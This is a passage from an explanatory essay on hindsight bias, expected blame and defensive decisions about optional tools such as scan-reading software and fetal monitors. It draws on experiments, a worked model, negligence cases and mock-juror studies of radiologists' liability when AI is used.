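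Images raise a further difficulty, because an expert who knows what is there may actually see more. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists a series of mammograms for three seconds each. Every image contained either a mass or a calcification, and the radiologists had to judge which. The researchers repeated the images with different amounts of visual noise, starting with either the clear version or the noisiest. They never told the radiologists where the abnormality was, so any advantage came from having seen the clear image.

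At the highest noise level, accuracy was 0.60 for images that the radiologists had already seen clearly and 0.55 for the others, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Both scores are poor, and the difference was not reliable when averaged over all noise levels. The result supports only the modest claim that a second radiologist may honestly see something in a poor image that the first had little chance of seeing. In *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020) had 16 radiologists sharpen blurred chest images until they found a nodule, then blur them again. According to Schill and colleagues, the results suggest that the bias is worse for nodules that are harder to see.

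Jurors can have the same experience. In a passage reproduced in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Leonard Berlin writes that once lay people can see an abnormality someone has pointed out, it is hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

The economist Kristóf Madarász treats such mistakes as *information projection*, which means acting as if other people had one's private information. In an example from *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012), a reviewer sees a large tumour on a later scan and uses its location to find the small one on the original X-ray. The reviewer forgets how much the later scan helped and underrates the radiologist, who had only the X-ray. Madarász argues that engineers who expect such reviewers will be reluctant to write down ambiguous warnings of a disaster. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, but the incentive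 is easy to recognise, because an uncertain warning helps little when it is written, and after a disaster it may look like proof that the writer knew of the danger.

Records can also protect whoever keeps them. A log of all 10,009 flags would show the reviewer what the police were facing, and a note of why an officer dismissed a flag would show that somebody had considered it. Software stores alerts automatically, but busy staff often don't write down why they ignored one, and they may have left by the time of the inquiry.

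### How large the distortion is

Hindsight bias is modest on average across experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42), slightly smaller than the average gap of 0.45 that Yeung and colleagues found between acts and omissions. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and called the overall effect small, at r = 0.17. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, so the two meta-analyses nearly agree. The 2004 paper also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and people who review decisions deal with real events.

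Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success from 2021 and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The 2021 study repeated the experiment in which people try to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and found an effect of d = 0.60 with 890 participants.

A modest bias can change many verdicts when the evidence is close to the threshold for liability. In the flood experiment, the two most common estimates were 5% and 15%, on either side of the 10% at which the city became liable, so a juror who moved from one to the other changed the verdict. If a tool's benefits were far below its costs, the same shift would not change the verdict. Hindsight bias therefore matters most for tools that a careful institution might have either used or left unused.

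Warning people about the bias does little. In the flood experiment, the judge told about half of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Fourteen of the 25 jurors who heard this warning held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not hear it. The groups are too small to rule out a slight benefit, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not get smaller effects. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the few successful attempts had made people write down reasons something else might have happened, while their own jurors only had to imagine alternatives.

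### When a finding of neglect is fair

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be good evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If reviewers know only that a patient died of an overlooked bleed, they have reason to suspect that somebody ignored a warning, and they are right to investigate. Once they have the trial results, the staffing records and the reasons for switching the program off, the death should add little to their view of the decision. It may still help with the next decision, since repeated deaths would show that overlooked bleeds are more common than the hospital thought.

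An institution's neglect can also be clear from what it knew beforehand. Suppose the police in the example could check each flag against their own files in five minutes, so that checking all 10,009 would take one person about five months. Suppose the check would clear 99% of the innocent people and wrongly clear one of the nine attackers. About 100 innocent people and eight attackers would remain, so roughly one in 14 would be dangerous. A force that knew of this check and never tried it could not excuse itself by pointing to the 10,000 false flags. Its failure would be just as serious if, by luck, nobody attacked that year.

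The same reasoning could count against the head of radiology. The evidence from her three-month trial justified switching the program off at the time. But if, in the next eight months, the supplier released a version with far fewer wrong flags and she knew about it, a reviewer could fairly fault her for never testing it, whether or not it would have caught the bleed that killed this patient.

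## How expected blame changes the decision, with a worked model

The head of radiology in the next town left her scan-reading program on because she feared what might happen to her if she switched it off. We can use a small model to work out when that fear is strong enough to change a decision. The model's numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate the pressure in any real hospital.

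### What society pays and what the decision-maker pays

Without the tool, a harm of size L occurs with probability p. If the institution uses the tool, it prevents that harm with probability e. Using it also harms other people by an amount F, whether or not the first harm would have occurred. At the hospital, F would include the delays to other patients while radiologists check wrong flags.

Without the tool, society can expect to lose p × L. With it, society can expect to lose p × (1 − e) × L, plus F. Using the tool is therefore worthwhile for society when

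p × e × L > F

The decision-maker faces different costs. If the harm occurs and she had not used the tool, she bears a share m of L in blame. If it occurs although she had used the tool, she bears a smaller share, n. She also bears a share u of F. These shares stand for whatever she would lose, such as her job or her good name, measured in the same units as the harm. Leaving the tool off costs her p × L × m on average, and using it costs her p × (1 − e) × L × n, plus u × F. Use pays her personally when

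p × L × [m − (1 − e) × n] > u × F

Suppose p = 0.01, L = 1,000, e = 0.2, F = 5, m = 0.5, n = 0.1 and u = 0.1. The tool prevents an expected harm of 2 at a cost of 5, so society is 3 worse off with it. The decision-maker avoids 4.2 in expected blame and bears a cost of only 0.5, so she is 3.7 better off.

Most of her gain comes from harms that the tool fails to prevent. The tool lowers her expected blame by 1.0 by preventing some harms, and by another 3.2 because reviewers hold her to account for a tenth of each remaining harm instead of half. Even a useless tool, with e = 0, would lower her expected blame by 4.0 at a personal cost of 0.5, while society would lose the full 5.

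A useless tool protects her only while reviewers don't know it is useless. If they knew, they would have no reason to blame her more for leaving it off, so m would fall to n and her gain would disappear. She therefore has little to gain from a rigorous trial. She also has little reason to improve the tool. Raising e from 0.2 to 0.6 would make the tool worthwhile for society, since it would prevent an expected harm of 6 at a cost of 5, but her own gain would rise only from 3.7 to 4.1.

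### When the shares push the other way

Blame can distort her decision only when she bears a larger share of some costs than of others. If she bore half of every cost, with m, n and u all at 0.5, she would compare 1.0 with 2.5 and leave the tool off, as society would prefer. Any other equal share would lead to the same choice. She chooses wrongly because reviewers notice a death but overlook a thousand small delays, which makes m much larger than u.

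A small difference between m and n is enough to make using the tool her better choice. With the other numbers unchanged, m only has to exceed 0.13, compared with the 0.1 she would bear if she used the tool and it failed. If owning a tool increases the blame for not using it, as the model of blame by Malle and colleagues implies, m might be below 0.13 at a hospital without the program and well above it at one with a licence. A manager who understood this might refuse to buy the program but keep it running if a predecessor had already bought it.

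She doesn't have to be selfish to use the tool, either. She would still use it if she gave society's loss of 3 the same weight as her own gain of 3.7. She would leave it off only if she gave society's loss at least about a quarter more weight than her own gain.

The opposite distortion appears if we swap two of the shares, so that m = 0.1 and u = 0.5, and lower the tool's cost to F = 1. The tool is now worthwhile for society, but the decision-maker leaves it off because using it would spare her only 0.2 in blame and she would bear 0.5 of the cost. The inactive officials whom Battini and Decarolis describe face a similar imbalance.

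| Case | Society: harm prevented against cost | Decision-maker: blame avoided against cost borne | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2 against 5 | 4.2 against 0.5 | Uses a tool that does more harm than good |
| Useless tool (e = 0) | 0 against 5 | 4.0 against 0.5 | Uses it anyway |
| Equal shares (m = n = u = 0.5) | 2 against 5 | 1.0 against 2.5 | Leaves it off, as society would prefer |
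| Swapped shares (m = 0.1, u = 0.5) and a cheaper tool (F = 1) | 2 against 1 | 0.2 against 0.5 | Leaves off a tool that does more good than harm |

Omission bias would lower m relative to u, and hindsight bias would raise m after a death. The experiments on these biases were not designed to measure the shares m and u, so they cannot show which effect is larger in a given institution.

### How strong a warning has to be

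Many tools only produce warnings, and people must decide which ones to act on. The *warning threshold* is how strong the evidence must be before an institution acts. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise, gives a formula for the best threshold. It measures a warning's strength by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the warning is when the threat is real than when it isn't. The police tool in the earlier example flagged 90% of future attackers and 1% of everyone else, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of 90.

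Before any warning, the odds that a threat is real are p/(1 − p). A warning multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. Acting is better than ignoring the warning when the new odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, this means that the institution should act when the likelihood ratio is above

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the police example, ten people in a population of a million will carry out an attack, so (1 − p)/p is about 100,000. Suppose that an attack does as much harm as 1,600 needless follow-ups, and that a follow-up would stop a real attacker one time in four. Ignoring a correct flag then does as much harm, on average, as 400 needless follow-ups. The best threshold is therefore a likelihood ratio of 100,000 ÷ 400, or 250, so the police are right to ignore a flag with a ratio of 90.

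Under the model's starting shares, the police chief bears half of the 1,600, or 800, if he ignores a correct flag. If he follows it up, he fails three times in four and bears a tenth of the harm each time, for an average of 120. Following up a correct flag therefore reduces his blame by 680, while he bears only 0.1 for a needless follow-up. His personal threshold is 100,000 × 0.1 ÷ 680, or about 15. He would follow up every flag from this tool, and also every flag from a much worse one that flagged 5% of innocent people, or about 50,000.

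With the swapped shares, his threshold would be 1,250. He would ignore a tool that flagged 90% of attackers and only one innocent person in a thousand, although its likelihood ratio of 900 is far above the 250 that society needs. Blame for a missed attack lowers the threshold and blame for harassing innocent people raises it, so the threshold can rise and fall from one scandal to the next without the tool getting any better at telling attackers from other people.

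### What reviewers will know that the expert does not

The model takes the decision-maker's shares of blame as given. Madarász built a theory of where excessive blame comes from and how experts change what they find out to avoid it. The theory starts from a bias called information projection and expresses its strength as a number.

Let q be the true probability that an expert had a certain piece of information at the time of a decision. A reviewer who has that information now believes the probability was

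(1 − ρ) × q + ρ

The parameter ρ (rho) measures the bias, from 0 for a reviewer with no bias to 1 for a reviewer who assumes the expert knew everything the reviewer knows. If the radiologist had a 20% chance of knowing where to look for a tumour and ρ is 0.5, the reviewer puts that chance at 60%. The formula doesn't change the reviewer's beliefs about information the reviewer doesn't have.

Reviewers with this bias underrate experts on average, even though the bias can also make them too generous after a success. Madarász shows this with the example of a dinner party. The host is equally likely to be kind or selfish. A kind host tries to cook whichever of fish or meat his guest prefers, but his only hint about her taste is right two times in three. A selfish host cooks what he likes himself, which suits her half the time.

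If the guest assumes that the host knew her taste, she concludes that he is certainly selfish when he serves the wrong dish, although there is still a 40% chance that he is kind. When he serves the right dish, she puts that chance at 67%, although 57% would be correct. She gets the right dish 7 times in 12, so her estimate averages 39% over many such dinners, even though half of the hosts are kind.

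A radiologist under review is in the same position as the host, except that the reviewer is judging his competence rather than his kindness. How much the reviewer underrates him depends on what Madarász calls the *information gap*, the factor by which the reviewer's later knowledge would have raised the radiologist's chance of success. The radiologist can't stop reviewers from learning things afterwards, but he can change the gap by choosing what to find out beforehand.

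Two pieces of information are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less useful, like a street address and a full postcode, and *complements* if having one makes the other more useful, like latitude and longitude. In Madarász's medical example, a radiologist has an X-ray that is good enough for treating the patient but could also order an MRI scan. If he expects reviewers to see an MRI scan later, he has a reason to order one now, because doing so narrows the gap between what they know and what he knew. In the other example, a social worker could phone a foster family, but the call would be hard to interpret. Reviewers will eventually learn whether the child was injured. An injury doesn't prove abuse by itself, but it might when combined with what the family said on the phone, so the social worker will have a better reputation on average if she doesn't call.

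Some invented figures show why the two react differently.

| What the expert knows beforehand | Chance of a correct judgement | Chance with the reviewer's later information added | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with the X-ray only | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Radiologist with the X-ray and an MRI scan | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Social worker who doesn't call | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Social worker who calls | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |

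Both extra checks make the expert more accurate. The scan narrows the gap, but the phone call widens it, because a reviewer who knows about the injury will find the family's words much clearer than they were at the time.

If reviewers were unbiased, an expert who cares about patients and reputation would order a test whenever its benefits exceeded its costs. An expert who expects biased reviewers orders some substitute tests that do more harm than good, such as biopsies that patients don't need, and skips some complementary tests that would have helped. Madarász's example of a complementary test is an early mammogram. It may be the best way to find a cancer in time, but it is often unclear and leaves an image for reviewers to search later.

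The theory predicts that institutions will adopt some optional tools and avoid others. The scan-reading program resembles the MRI scan, because reviewers can run it on the stored images after a death and will have less to discover if the hospital has already run it. A police database of vague tips resembles the phone call if the tips make sense only alongside facts that emerge after an attack. Fear of the same biased reviewers could lead a hospital to run an unnecessary program and a police force to stop collecting tips it needs.

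### Why closer review can make decisions worse

In Madarász's model, reviewing more cases helps an organisation distinguish good experts from lucky ones if reviewers are unbiased, and experts then have no reason to distort their work. If reviewers are biased, experts distort their work more in both directions as a review becomes more likely. A more thorough investigation also gives these reviewers more information that the expert could not have had, which lowers their opinion of him. The theory therefore predicts that as legal pressure on doctors rises, the average doctor's reputation falls and medicine becomes less efficient.

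The usual remedies don't solve this problem. A tax on tests would reduce their number, but doctors would still prefer tests that protect them to those that expose them. Raising every doctor's rating to correct for harsh reviewers wouldn't work either, because each doctor could still improve his rating by choosing tests defensively.

Madarász suggests reviewing successes more often than failures. If the reviewer's later information would have raised good and bad experts' chances of success by the same factor, the bias distorts only the judgements that follow failures. An organisation that examined only successes would then remove the incentive completely, and it could still work out each expert's failure rate by counting the successes. Public inquiries do the opposite, because they start with a failure and investigate until they can explain it. A hospital could hardly refuse to examine a death.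 Madarász also accepts that failures might be more informative if reviewers were unbiased.

The theory assumes that reviewers can see whether the expert ordered a test. If the expert could order one secretly, he would order too many of both kinds, because he would seem to have solved a harder problem than he had. The theory also cannot predict which information reviewers will project most strongly. Madarász supports it with surveys in which doctors reported ordering unnecessary tests and avoiding useful ones. These reports fit the theory but don't show that projection caused the behavior.

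### Whether people see the bias coming

Experts will protect themselves in these ways only if they expect reviewers to be biased. They might not expect this, since an expert who projects his own ignorance could assume that reviewers will remember how little anyone knew. *Biases of Others* (Madarasz, Danz and Wang, 2014) tested this by having principals assess agents. Principals who had better information than the agents overestimated how much the agents would act as if they had it too. The agents anticipated this mistake, as shown by their choice of pay scheme and their estimates of what the principals believed.

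*The Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2018), a later version, compared the results with a model in which a single number, ρ, sets both how far people project and how well they foresee projection by others. The model implies that people foresee the bias but underestimate it, because their own projection hides part of it from them. If ρ is 0.3, an agent misses 0.3 of a bias of 0.3, which is 0.09, and so expects a bias of about 0.21. The paper found that the results fitted this relationship closely. According to Madarász (2019), most people were partly biased and partly anticipated the bias of others.

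Madarász (2013), in *Projection Equilibrium*, notes that the agents foresaw the projection, and so expected unfair reviews, even without much feedback. A hospital manager who has never faced an inquiry might therefore still fear one, although a laboratory task is very different from a public investigation into a death.

If people underestimate the bias, institutions react to it less. Madarász applies this to negligence cases in *Projective Thinking*. The model predicts that judges find people liable too often and that people do not fully expect it. But underestimating the bias would not always change the decision. Suppose that in the worked model fair reviewers would set m at 0.3 and biased ones set it at 0.5. A decision-maker who foresaw only 70% of the difference would expect 0.44. Using the tool would still reduce her expected blame by 3.6, which exceeds her personal cost of 0.5.

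### Managers who knowingly choose second best

These experiments show that people can foresee unfair judgement, but not that managers act on that expectation at work. The survey of 950 German public managers by Artinger and colleagues is closer to real decisions. On average, managers considered 2.5 out of ten decisions defensive, and 17% considered at least half of their most important decisions defensive. Such decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy. Managers at each level forwarded the survey invitations to the level below, so those who feared what their subordinates would report could have withheld them, which would make the figures too low.

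One manager was fairly sure that a senior member of the team should move elsewhere, but kept the person to avoid a conflict. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months, and some of the team began looking for other jobs. The manager would have faced the conflict personally, while colleagues and the public bore most of the harm from avoiding it. This is the same imbalance as in the worked model, where a low u makes a harmful choice look less harmful than it is.

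Other examples have less to do with blame. One manager stayed with a poor computer-support contractor because looking for a better one would have taken effort. Some managers named politics as a cause of defensive decisions, but managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more defensive decisions than the others. Artinger and colleagues suspect that politics had become a convenient scapegoat. Managers' explanations of why they chose an option they thought second best are therefore weaker evidence than their admission that they chose it.

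In a 2025 study of 315 managers by Artinger and colleagues, managers in less blaming teams tended to make fewer defensive decisions, though the correlation was moderate (−0.31). All the factors in the survey together accounted for only about 13% of the differences between managers. The researchers' first estimate is that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue.

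Neither study measured anything like m, n or u, but they show that a large share of managers will choose an option they think is worse, which the worked model requires.

### Safety in doing what others do

A decision-maker can also protect herself by copying other institutions. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers receive useful information about the investment, and the others receive noise that they cannot tell apart from it. Two able managers tend to receive the same information because it reflects the investment's true prospects, while noise is random.

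Two managers who follow their own information and reach the same decision therefore look more competent than two who disagree. Suppose that half of all managers are able, that two able managers always agree, and that any other pair agrees half the time. A reviewer should then put the chance that the second manager is able at 60% if the two agree and 33% if they disagree.

The second manager therefore has a reason to copy the first even when her own information suggests that the first was wrong. If both turn out to be wrong, she can share the blame, since the same bad luck may have misled able people. If she chooses differently and fails, reviewers will suspect that she never understood the problem. Reviewers who realise that managers copy each other will learn little from her agreement, but they can still hold disagreement against her.

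The argument depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, agreement would not indicate ability, and managers in the model would have no reason to copy each other. Shared mistakes seem plausible among hospitals that read the same research and buy from the same suppliers, but less so where each hospital has tested a tool on its own patients, because good trials in different places can produce different results.

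In the worked model, what other hospitals do would change m and n, but not the patients, the program, or the chance that it would save a life. If every hospital nearby runs the program, the head of radiology might face the starting shares of 0.5 for leaving it off and 0.1 for using it and failing, and she would gain by using it. If no other hospital runs it, her share might be only 0.1 for leaving it off and 0.3 for relying on an unfamiliar program that then failed. Using it would then increase her expected blame by 1.4, so she would leave it off even if it were free.

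## Medicine: tests, monitors and AI readings that doctors could have used

A doctor is negligent if their care falls below the *standard of care*, the level the law expects of a competent professional. Courts have usually determined that level by asking what other doctors do. But custom doesn't settle every case, so a hospital can't assume it is legally safe to leave a program switched off just because neighbouring hospitals do the same. Two American decisions, one about tugboats and the other about an eye test, show why.

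### When following custom is no defence

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Radio reports from Arlington forecast stronger winds. On the afternoon of 8 March, the master of another tow put in at the Delaware Breakwater because he had learned of the morning forecast and seen his barometer falling. Three more tows followed him. The *Montrose* and *Hooper* received no forecast, because the only radios on board were the crew's own sets, which did not work. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day and two barges sank.

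In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand, whose formula the flood experiment used, held tugs liable for lacking suitable radios. Their owner could fairly say that radios were not customary, since only one coastal company supplied them. But Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and plainly useful.

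Hand had better evidence than most reviewers about what the unused device would have done, because other tows had taken shelter after hearing a forecast. But he also reasoned that, since some owners had thought radios necessary, "they were right, and the others too slack". By that argument, a few early adopters can make everyone else look negligent. This is persuasive for a cheap radio that nobody had a reason to reject, but less so for a scan-reading program that two hospitals have each tested and only one has kept. Hand also considered the price of a radio but not the hours tugs would lose by sheltering when forecasts were wrong.

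The second case concerned Barbara Helling, who had seen two eye doctors for years, mostly about her contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure slowly destroys the optic nerve. She had already lost almost all of her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease. The doctors won at trial and on a first appeal.

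In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington overturned both results. Quoting Hand, it held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury would decide only the damages. The majority described the test as simple, inexpensive and harmless, and thought that the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as patients over 40.

That reasoning starts from the patient who lost her sight, but the doctors had to decide beforehand whether to test all 25,000. If the test wrongly raised suspicion in 2% of healthy people, about 500 of them would need further examination in order to find one case. Testing might still be worth doing, since treatment can stop the disease and lost sight can't be restored, but the majority never weighed those examinations against that benefit. It could also have ruled on the narrower ground that a patient who kept coming back with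 eye trouble may have been at higher risk than the one in 25,000 figure, which described everyone under 40.

Justice Utter agreed with the result but worried about "a stigma of moral blame" on doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He preferred to make them compensate Helling without finding them at fault, because they could have prevented the harm with a harmless test and she should not have to bear the loss. The prospect of paying would still have given doctors a reason to test.

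Few other states followed *Helling*, and the majority itself called the case unique. But Washington's Supreme Court kept the rule in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), even after the state passed a new statute on medical negligence.

### Extra tests and the fear of lawsuits

Doctors can fear a lawsuit over a test they left out even if they don't know these cases. A doctor practices *defensive medicine* when they depart from sound practice mainly because of the threat of being sued. This can mean doing more, such as ordering an unnecessary scan, or doing less, such as turning away risky patients.

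In May 2003, when malpractice insurance was unstable, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* (2005), 93% of the 824 who replied said they practised defensive medicine, and 43% of those who described their most recent defensive act had used unnecessary imaging.

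Almost as many respondents, 42%, had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications. Since 92% reported extra tests, referrals or similar precautions, at least a third must have done both. The same fear led them to use scanners more and offer risky procedures less, which makes sense if they expected to be blamed for missed diagnoses and botched operations.

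*The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a review of 27 surveys covering 14,603 doctors, found rates of defensive medicine ranging from 6.7% among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands to 99.8% among general practitioners in Iran. Differences in legal systems and in what each survey counted as defensive may each explain part of that range.

Spending records are better evidence than doctors' own accounts. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, while states were changing their malpractice laws. Reforms that directly reduced the legal pressure on doctors cut medical spending by 5 to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications, so patients had apparently gained little from the care that doctors stopped giving. *How Liability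 Law Affects Medical Productivity* (Kessler and McClellan, 2002) found that legal pressure affected decisions about diagnosis more than decisions about treatment, as one would expect if doctors mainly feared overlooking something.

In NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, Kessler traces part of the problem to insurance. When an insurer covers a scan, neither the doctor nor the patient pays much for it. But a lawsuit takes up the doctor's time and damages their reputation, and malpractice insurance doesn't make up for either loss. In the worked model, this means u is low and m is high.

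US military medicine comes close to the imagined case in which the law gives a hospital full immunity. Active-duty service members can sue over treatment in civilian hospitals but not in military ones. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference to estimate the effect of legal risk. As Healthcare Dive reported, doctors with immunity ordered fewer tests and procedures, which reduced inpatient spending by 5% with no measurable harm to patients. This estimate covers only the effect of lawsuits, so it leaves out other kinds of blame.

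Later evidence on damage caps, which limit how much a court can award, is less clear. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* examined nine states that introduced caps between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending on older patients did not fall significantly, and spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%. Doctors who feared lawsuits less may have taken on riskier patients and performed more of the procedures that paid well. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to change what doctors do, but its net effect on spending is small and may be zero. Even if nearly every doctor in a survey admits to some defensive medicine, it may account for little of what hospitals spend.

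### A prostate test that a doctor left out

Individual cases may frighten doctors more than the averages justify. One case well known in American family medicine involved the PSA test, a blood test that can reveal prostate cancer but can also lead to treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) retold the case in 2004. Daniel Merenstein, then a doctor in his third year of specialist training, explained the test's advantages and drawbacks to a 53-year-old man. They decided against it, and Merenstein recorded the decision. He never saw the man again. The man's next doctor ordered the test without discussing it, got a very high result, and later diagnosed incurable prostate cancer. The man sued Merenstein and his training programme.

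Merenstein described the trial in *Winners and Losers* (2004). Four doctors testified that they tested men over 50 without discussion. The patient's lawyer attacked evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on research, as a way to save money. The jury cleared Merenstein but found the training programme liable for $1 million. Merenstein wrote that he ordered more tests afterwards and was more nervous around patients.

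Helling's doctors followed custom and lost because the court thought custom required too little testing. Merenstein's programme taught its doctors to follow the research, and it lost after witnesses testified that doctors customarily tested. A doctor who knew both cases might conclude that only testing is legally safe. That conclusion would be a poor guide to patients' health, because nobody knows whether an earlier test would have saved Merenstein's patient.

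The case also does not show that doctors used the test so much because they feared lawsuits. In 2002, a national panel on preventive care advised doctors not to order it without first discussing its uncertain benefits and possible harms. *The Liability of Giving Patients a Choice* (2005) cites a 2001 survey in which only 17% of doctors would have let the patient's preferences decide whether to test. About a third of men who had the test did not know they had been tested. Many of their doctors probably believed that testing was right, and if so, their decisions were not defensive, even if little evidence supported them.

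### Monitors in the delivery room

Electronic fetal monitoring is a better case for studying how a doubtful technology spreads, because randomised trials have measured its effects. The monitor records a baby's heart rate continuously during labour. In the older method, a midwife or nurse listens to the heartbeat at regular intervals.

Alfirevic, Devane and colleagues (2017), in a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women.

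| Outcome | Risk with continuous monitoring, relative to regular listening | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Death of the baby | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |

Monitoring halved the risk of seizures but raised the caesarean rate by more than half. The trials found no clear effect on deaths or on cerebral palsy, a lasting disability that leads to some of the largest lawsuits in medicine. Both outcomes are rare, so the trials could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

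The monitor produces so many false alarms because the harm it is meant to detect is rare. Nelson and colleagues (1996), in *Uncertain Value of Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Predicting Cerebral Palsy*, found that among babies of normal weight whose recordings showed heart-rate patterns associated with cerebral palsy, only about one in 500 had the condition. If a doctor performs a caesarean for every such recording, almost all the mothers have surgery that could not have prevented the condition. But when a child does have cerebral palsy, a lawyer can show the jury the recording and ask why nobody acted.

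American hospitals used electronic fetal monitors in about 45% of labours in 1980 and 85% in 2002. Legal fear is a plausible reason to keep them, since a hospital without a recording would have to explain why it had none. It is a weaker explanation of why hospitals bought them, because the machines came into use around 1970, before the trials, and many doctors believed they would prevent brain damage. The monitors also let one nurse watch several patients on screens, whereas checking the heartbeat by ear at regular intervals requires a nurse to visit each bedside. A hospital that has arranged its staffing around the screens would need more nurses to return to listening.

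In US birth records from 1989 to 2001, more legal exposure for doctors seems to have led to fewer procedures. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) found that caesareans and other procedures became more common where states capped damages, and less common where states stopped making one defendant pay another's share, which left doctors liable for more of their own mistakes. Fear of blame for a missed warning may still cause some caesareans, but if it were the main influence, capping damages should have reduced them.

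### What mock jurors make of AI advice

Scan-reading software, like the fetal monitor, leaves a record that a lawyer can use later. The software's record is easier to understand because it is an opinion on the same scan the radiologist read.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how information about AI might affect jurors' views of a radiologist who missed a diagnosis. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

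| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also found nothing, and how often it is wrong when it finds nothing | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found the abnormality, and how often its flags are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when she rejected a correct AI flag than when she used no AI. They were not significantly more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when there was no AI. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, concluded in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

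This gives radiologists a reason to leave a program off, but the reason is weaker than it appears, because the percentages apply only after a miss and the program may prevent some misses. Suppose a radiologist would overlook 100 bleeds on her own and the program would flag all of them. If she used no AI and each case went to one of these jurors, about 56 jurors would side against her. With the program on, she would do no worse if she heeded just 23 flags, since 73% of the remaining 77 is also about 56. If she heeded half the flags, the number would fall to about 37. The calculation leaves out blame for acting on wrong flags, which would count against the program.

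In the brain bleed case, 49% of jurors who learned how often the AI's flags were wrong sided with the patient, compared with 73% of those who did not. That suggests some jurors can understand why a sensible person might reject a correct warning, at least when they are told about the false ones. The effect was much smaller in the lung cancer case, so a hospital could not rely on it.

Blame depends on procedure as well as accuracy. The same team used the brain-bleed case again in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In every version shown to the 282 participants, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleed, and a clot-dissolving drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice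 claims* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

The second reading did not help the patient. Jurors may have taken the first reading as a sign of care, or as proof that the radiologist had formed her own opinion, and the experiment can't show which. Either way, a hospital that learned of this result would have a reason to require two readings, even if the extra reading caught no more bleeds and made other patients wait longer.

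Doctors may face similar judgements when AI recommends a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. In March 2020, the researchers asked 2,000 US adults whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, and they analysed the answers of the roughly 1,350 who passed the study's checks.

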